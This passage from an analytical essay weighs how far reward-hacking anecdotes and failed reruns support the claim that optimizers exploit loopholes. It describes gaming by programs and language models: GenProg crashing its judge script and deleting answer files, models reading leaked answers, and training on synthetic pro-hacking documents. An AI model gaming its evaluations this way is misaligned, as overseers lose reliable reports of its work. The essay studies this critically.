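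A language model may also have read about an exploit before encountering it, whereas a population of random control programs has to find everything by accident. In some experiments, researchers make sure the model has. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. One retells OpenAI's story about the boat that drove in circles. The prompt in the later training also hinted at the available hacks. The hacking in such an experiment is genuine, but the models didn't discover it independently, and it isn't entirely independent of the old stories.

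These differences suggest that language models should find known exploits more easily than a search from scratch would. But language models also start with tendencies learned from human writing, and most human programmers try to solve the problem. Punch's search had no such bias against putting all its carbon atoms in the same place. So a rate measured in a language model could overestimate or underestimate the rate for an evolutionary search, and there is no obvious way to correct it.

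The general process carries over better than the numbers. In both kinds of system, an exploit that turns up by chance can become more common because it scores well, as the Q\*bert glitch seems to have done. But an exploit's starting frequency can be a poor guide to how soon it takes over. Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacks more at first doesn't necessarily reach constant hacking sooner, and that the learning rate or the order of the problems can change the timing. The problem may be worse in evolution, because an exploit that no random program could perform may become easy after a hundred generations of ordinary improvement.

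The most relevant counts for agents that start from nothing still come from experiments with such agents, including Pan and colleagues' study and the original Camera Dropbox experiment. Neither used an evolutionary algorithm.

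## How much should a failed rerun lower confidence that optimizers find loopholes in general?

Usually very little, although it depends on what someone means by "in general". People use reward-hacking stories to support at least three claims:

1. Optimizers sometimes exploit loopholes.
2. Optimizers usually exploit a loophole that is within reach and scores higher than the intended behaviour. This is the general claim.
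3. More capable optimizers exploit loopholes more often.

One sound case proves that optimizers sometimes find loopholes, and there are several. Feldt, for example, traced his suspiciously good aircraft brakes to a specific overflow, and discrediting another story doesn't change that. Even weak stories can be strong evidence together. If ten independent stories each had only a 22 per cent chance of being true, the chance that at least one was true would still be 92 per cent.

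The general claim is about how often optimizers find loopholes, so testing it requires counting the runs in which an optimizer could have used a loophole and didn't. Showing that hacking increases with capability requires comparing weaker and stronger optimizers in the same environment. Anecdotes rarely include these counts or comparisons. If a list contains more stories about recent systems, that may only be because more people are watching them.

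### What a list of successes leaves out

When Lehman and colleagues asked their field for surprising anecdotes, nobody had a reason to send in an experiment that went as planned. They write that selecting for something other than what the researcher intended is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". That may be true, but it describes a share of the surprises, not of the experiments. They also say that the diversity of their anecdotes shows how common such surprises are. Diversity is poor evidence of how often surprises happen in any one kind of system, though it is good evidence that they happen in many kinds.

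Suppose researchers have run 2,000 experiments in which a loophole was available. If half of them ended in reward hacking, there would be 1,000 stories, and if only 2 per cent did, there would be 40. Either number is enough to fill Krakovna's original list of 30, so the list is almost no evidence of which rate is right. If someone picked one of the 2,000 experiments at random and it had ended in reward hacking, that single case would be stronger evidence, because it is 25 times as likely at the higher rate.

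The essay *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* makes a similar argument about news. Because the media select the least representative events, reading more stories can leave people with a worse picture of the world, even if the stories are mostly true.

Adding negative cases to a collection of examples doesn't make it show how often reward hacking happens if the people compiling it decide how many to add. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines examples from eleven public sources and includes similar numbers of hacked and clean responses. This is useful for testing software that detects reward hacking, but the dataset's design set the proportion of hacked responses.

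*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) comes closer to testing the general claim. The researchers planted loopholes in text-based games, such as a file containing the solution or a way to read the opponent's instructions. Software records whether a language model uses the loophole, so runs in which it doesn't are counted too. The resulting rates still apply only to the kinds of loophole that researchers think to plant.

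### Taking one story away

A selected story should have raised confidence in the general claim only slightly, so learning that it is false should lower confidence only slightly. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident in the claim, which is odds of 9 to 1, and then learns that one of the stories they relied on is false. If the story had multiplied their odds by 1.5, they should now divide by 1.5, which gives 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. If it had multiplied their odds by only 1.1, their confidence should fall to 89 per cent.

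These figures apply only if the story is definitely false, which a failed rerun seldom shows. In the crane example, a failed reconstruction left a 23 per cent chance that the story was false. If the other explanations for the failure do not affect the general claim, confidence in that claim falls from 90 to about 89 per cent, even for a story that had multiplied its odds by 1.5.

Someone who had given one story far more weight should lower their confidence by more. If a vivid anecdote raised it from 50 to 90 per cent, they should return to 50 per cent when the anecdote turns out to be false. But their original mistake was to let one selected story multiply the odds by nine.

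### Stories from the same collection

Discarding one story and trusting the rest as much as before assumes that its failure is not evidence against them. That may be wrong if they all come from the same collection, because one false story is a reason to trust the whole collection less.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002) study a problem like this in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*. In their model, a reliable instrument always gives the true result and an unreliable one gives random results. We can treat a collection of anecdotes as the instrument and the general claim as the hypothesis.

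In their numerical example, confidence in the hypothesis starts at 50 per cent, and the instrument has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable. An unreliable instrument gives a positive report half the time. The reported event has a 75 per cent chance of happening if the hypothesis is true and a 25 per cent chance if it is false. One positive report raises confidence in the hypothesis to 62.5 per cent. A second report of the same event raises it to 66.7 per cent if it comes from the same instrument and to 70 per cent if it comes from an independent one.

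In this model, using the same instrument twice is sometimes better than using two independent ones. If an unreliable instrument would rarely give a positive report, two positive reports from the same instrument are good evidence that it is reliable, and this can outweigh the benefit of using a second instrument.

That exception doesn't help collections of exploits, because they contain only positive reports. *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) treats unreliable sources as systematically biased rather than random, which fits these collections better. Suppose an unreliable collection would report an exploit whatever had happened. With the other numbers unchanged, the first report raises confidence to 58 per cent, and a second from the same collection adds nothing. A second report from an independent source raises it to 65 per cent. This is a good reason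 not to count a story twice when the entry in Krakovna's spreadsheet was taken from Lehman and colleagues.

Both models are too harsh in one respect. If a source is either perfectly reliable or worthless, one false story proves that all its other stories are worthless too. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) raises the related concern that an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information in either model. A collection with dozens of entries from different experimenters is more likely to be partly right.

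A more realistic approach is to treat a collection's accuracy, the share of its stories that are true, as an unknown number. One way to describe someone's beliefs about that number is a Beta(8,2) distribution, which has an average of 8/(8 + 2), or 80 per cent. Each story that a check confirms adds one to the first parameter, and each story found to be false adds one to the second.

| Stories checked | Distribution | Expected accuracy |
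|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(8,2) | 80% |
| One, which is false | Beta(8,3) | 73% |
| Ten chosen at random, of which six are false | Beta(12,8) | 60% |

Even with the last result, we would expect about 40 stories in a collection of 70 to be true: the four that passed the check and 36 of the other 60.

One false story lowers the average less when the starting belief is firmer. Beta(80,20) has the same average as Beta(8,2) but represents ten times as much evidence, so its average would fall only from 80 to 79 per cent. With Beta(0.8,0.2), which suits someone who thinks the stories in the collection are either almost all true or almost all false, the average would fall from 80 to 40 per cent.

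These calculations also assume that the stories were checked at random. People are more likely to check a story that is famous or sounds suspicious, and finding a suspicious story false is weaker evidence about the rest. A failed rerun is even weaker evidence than that. If the crane story came from a collection we expected to be 80 per cent accurate, the failed reconstruction would lower that figure only to about 79 per cent.

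Nobody seems to have published a systematic audit of either Krakovna's spreadsheet or Lehman and colleagues' collection, though Gwern thoroughly investigated one story, the tank story. An audit could trace ten random entries to their first records instead of rerunning every experiment. That would give a rough estimate of how often the summaries are wrong, but it wouldn't catch an experimenter who misunderstood their own result.

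### When the story survives but the claim suffers

If the rerun failed because the crane story is false, nobody should use the story as an example again. Yet even this explanation, the most damaging one for the story, may do very little to weaken the general claim that optimizers find loopholes. It removes one success from the evidence but doesn't add a case in which an optimizer failed to exploit a loophole within its reach.

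If the original run was lucky, a failed rerun is evidence against the general claim, even though the story is true. Suppose someone recovers the crane program and the old seed produces the exploit again, but 40 new seeds don't. The optimizer then nearly always missed a loophole that would have raised its score, which shouldn't usually happen if optimizers find loopholes in general.

Suppose we start out 90 per cent confident that optimizers find loopholes in general. Suppose also that optimizers would find the loophole in most runs in 80 per cent of such environments if that claim is true, and in 20 per cent if it is false. A low discovery rate is then four times as likely if the claim is false, so our confidence falls to 69 per cent. If the figures are 60 and 40 per cent instead, it falls only to 86 per cent. Running more seeds would make us more certain that the rate is low, but the evidence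 would still come from one environment.

Q\*bert is a milder case. The story is true, but two of the three main runs never learned to use a glitch worth almost a million points. Anyone who cites the story as evidence that optimizers find loopholes in general should count those two runs as well.

A defender of the general claim could reply that a loophole the optimizer rarely finds wasn't within reach. That may be right in a particular case, but if defenders say it after every failed rerun, the claim becomes true by definition and no longer predicts anything. Both sides should therefore agree before a rerun on what counts as within reach.

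If somebody has patched the loophole, a failed rerun is almost no evidence about the story or the general claim, because there was nothing to exploit. A rerun that doesn't closely match the original setup is usually weak evidence about both too. But if the new optimizer is capable and the loophole is still open and within its reach, the rerun is a good new test of the general claim, though a poor test of the story.

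### Reruns that find a different exploit

Sometimes a rerun doesn't reproduce the famous exploit but finds another one. Two simulators that followed Karl Sims's work show how this can happen.

Sims's jumpers had exploited the bug in his collision code. Krcah fully reimplemented Sims's virtual creatures and simulated their movement with an existing physics library, ODE. Lehman and colleagues describe his later attempts to make creatures jump, apparently with this system. Apart from the motionless towers, Krcah's first jumpers were about 15 cm tall and rose about 7 cm.

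To rule out the towers, he changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now seemed to jump almost ten times as high. When he watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long, thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

Lehman and colleagues don't mention a similar bug in Krcah's simulator, so his work would count as a failed attempt to reproduce that particular exploit. But evolution did exploit a badly chosen score twice in his work.

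Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the steps so long that their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, and the robots used the energy this added to vibrate their way across the ground. The researchers fixed the problem by raising the minimum size, adding damping on contact with the ground and changing how they calculated the time step.

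Sims's swimmers had also benefited from time steps that were too long, but they did so by twitching small body parts in water. Someone who searched Cheney's results only for twitching would have missed the exploit.

A famous exploit can be hard to reproduce even in an environment where hacking is common. Suppose an environment has ten loopholes, and each run has an independent 10 per cent chance of exploiting each one. A new run then has a 90 per cent chance of missing the famous exploit but a 65 per cent chance of exploiting at least one of the ten loopholes. Researchers who intend to count any exploit as a success should define beforehand what qualifies as one.

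Krcah's and Cheney's results are also selected, since they appear in a collection of surprises. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies* lists several other systems, including one by Komosinski and colleagues that evolved swimmers and crawlers, and one by Lipson and Pollack, who built real robots from crawlers evolved in simulation. Estimating how often searches use loopholes would require finding out how many of these did. Building the robot is a good check, because a way of crawling that depends on a simulator bug shouldn't work on a real floor.

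### What happened when someone checked GenProg's repairs

GenProg uses evolution to repair bugs in other programs. It makes small changes to the faulty code and favours versions that pass more tests. Lehman and colleagues include three stories about it. When asked to fix a sorting program, GenProg made it return an empty list, which the tests accepted because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, a candidate program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the test then gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors. In a third, a limit on processor use led to programs that slept forever.

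These stories don't show how often optimizers find loopholes. But GenProg's developers also reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in real software and published the patches. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked those patches, along with patches from two related systems, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*.

| System | Defects with a reported repair | Defects with a patch that passes the original tests | Defects with a correct patch |
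|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the reported repairs failed tests they were supposed to have passed. The software that ran the tests often didn't check the output. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program finished without reporting an error, and 137 of GenProg's 155 libtiff patches produced wrong output. For the programming language PHP, GenProg used the patched PHP to run the script that judged the patch, so a patch that made the script crash could count as a success.

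Even the patches that did pass the tests were mostly bad. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of GenProg's 110 such patches were equivalent to deleting code or making the program return early. These patches can pass when only one test uses a feature and that test exposes the bug, because removing the feature removes the failure. One libtiff patch deleted a faulty security check, which restored an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code.

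So the re-examination badly damaged GenProg's reputation as a repair tool but made it a stronger example of reward hacking. If every wrong patch that the evaluation accepted counts as gaming, GenProg gamed the evaluation on 53 defects, repaired two and found nothing for the other 50. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) applies a stricter standard to language models, counting an undeserved pass as reward hacking only if there is evidence of a specific illegitimate mechanism behind it. Some GenProg patches might not meet that standard, but crashing the judge surely would.

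Someone who had believed the 55 repairs were correct should now be more confident that optimizers find loopholes in general, but by less than 53 independent cases would justify, because a few flaws in the test software account for many of them. Correct repairs were also hard for GenProg to find. A later system could produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only three of those patches were among the changes GenProg could make. The results are therefore better evidence about searches with no good correct option than about searches that have one.

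Qi and colleagues also reran GenProg on the same defects with the same seeds, after correcting the test software and adding tests that exposed the bad patches. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. After they added tests for these too, it produced none. Because the researchers had closed the loopholes one by one, someone who saw only this last result might wrongly conclude that GenProg doesn't game tests.

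This outcome is worse than those in the three stories Lehman and colleagues tell, where fixing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs. Both accounts can be true, since they concern different experiments, but the benchmark is better evidence of what usually happens because it includes the failures.

Other researchers later rebuilt GenProg in Java. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) warns that this version might not produce exactly the same results as the original. Each search also stopped at its first patch, so a search that returned a wrong patch found a loophole first but might have found a correct repair later.

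Checks like these used to be rare in this field. According to *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020), researchers had mostly judged repair systems by how many programs passed all their tests. If nobody looks beyond the score, reward hacking looks like ordinary success and doesn't get added to lists of anecdotes. So the lists may miss many exploits as well as many runs without exploits.

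A recent audit of a language model found a much lower rate. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes 712 attempts by one of them at computing tasks, of which 500 passed. Another language model reviewed those passes and judged 24 of them, or 4.8 per cent, to be reward hacking. These came from 10 of the 89 tasks, and some involved reading leaked answers or copying a fix from a public code repository. The other 79 tasks may have had no loophole, or the model may have ignored one, so the 4.8 per cent isn't the discovery rate needed to assess the general claim either.

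GenProg's record also doesn't fit well with the claim that more capable optimizers hack more. Qi and colleagues wrote a very simple program, Kali, that could only remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 of 105 defects, compared with GenProg's 18, and correct patches for three, compared with GenProg's two. Finding this loophole therefore doesn't require a sophisticated search. Prophet, which had learned from successful human patches, correctly repaired 14 of the same defects. It had information that GenProg lacked, so the comparison isn't clean, but it shows that a better optimizer may also be better at the intended task.
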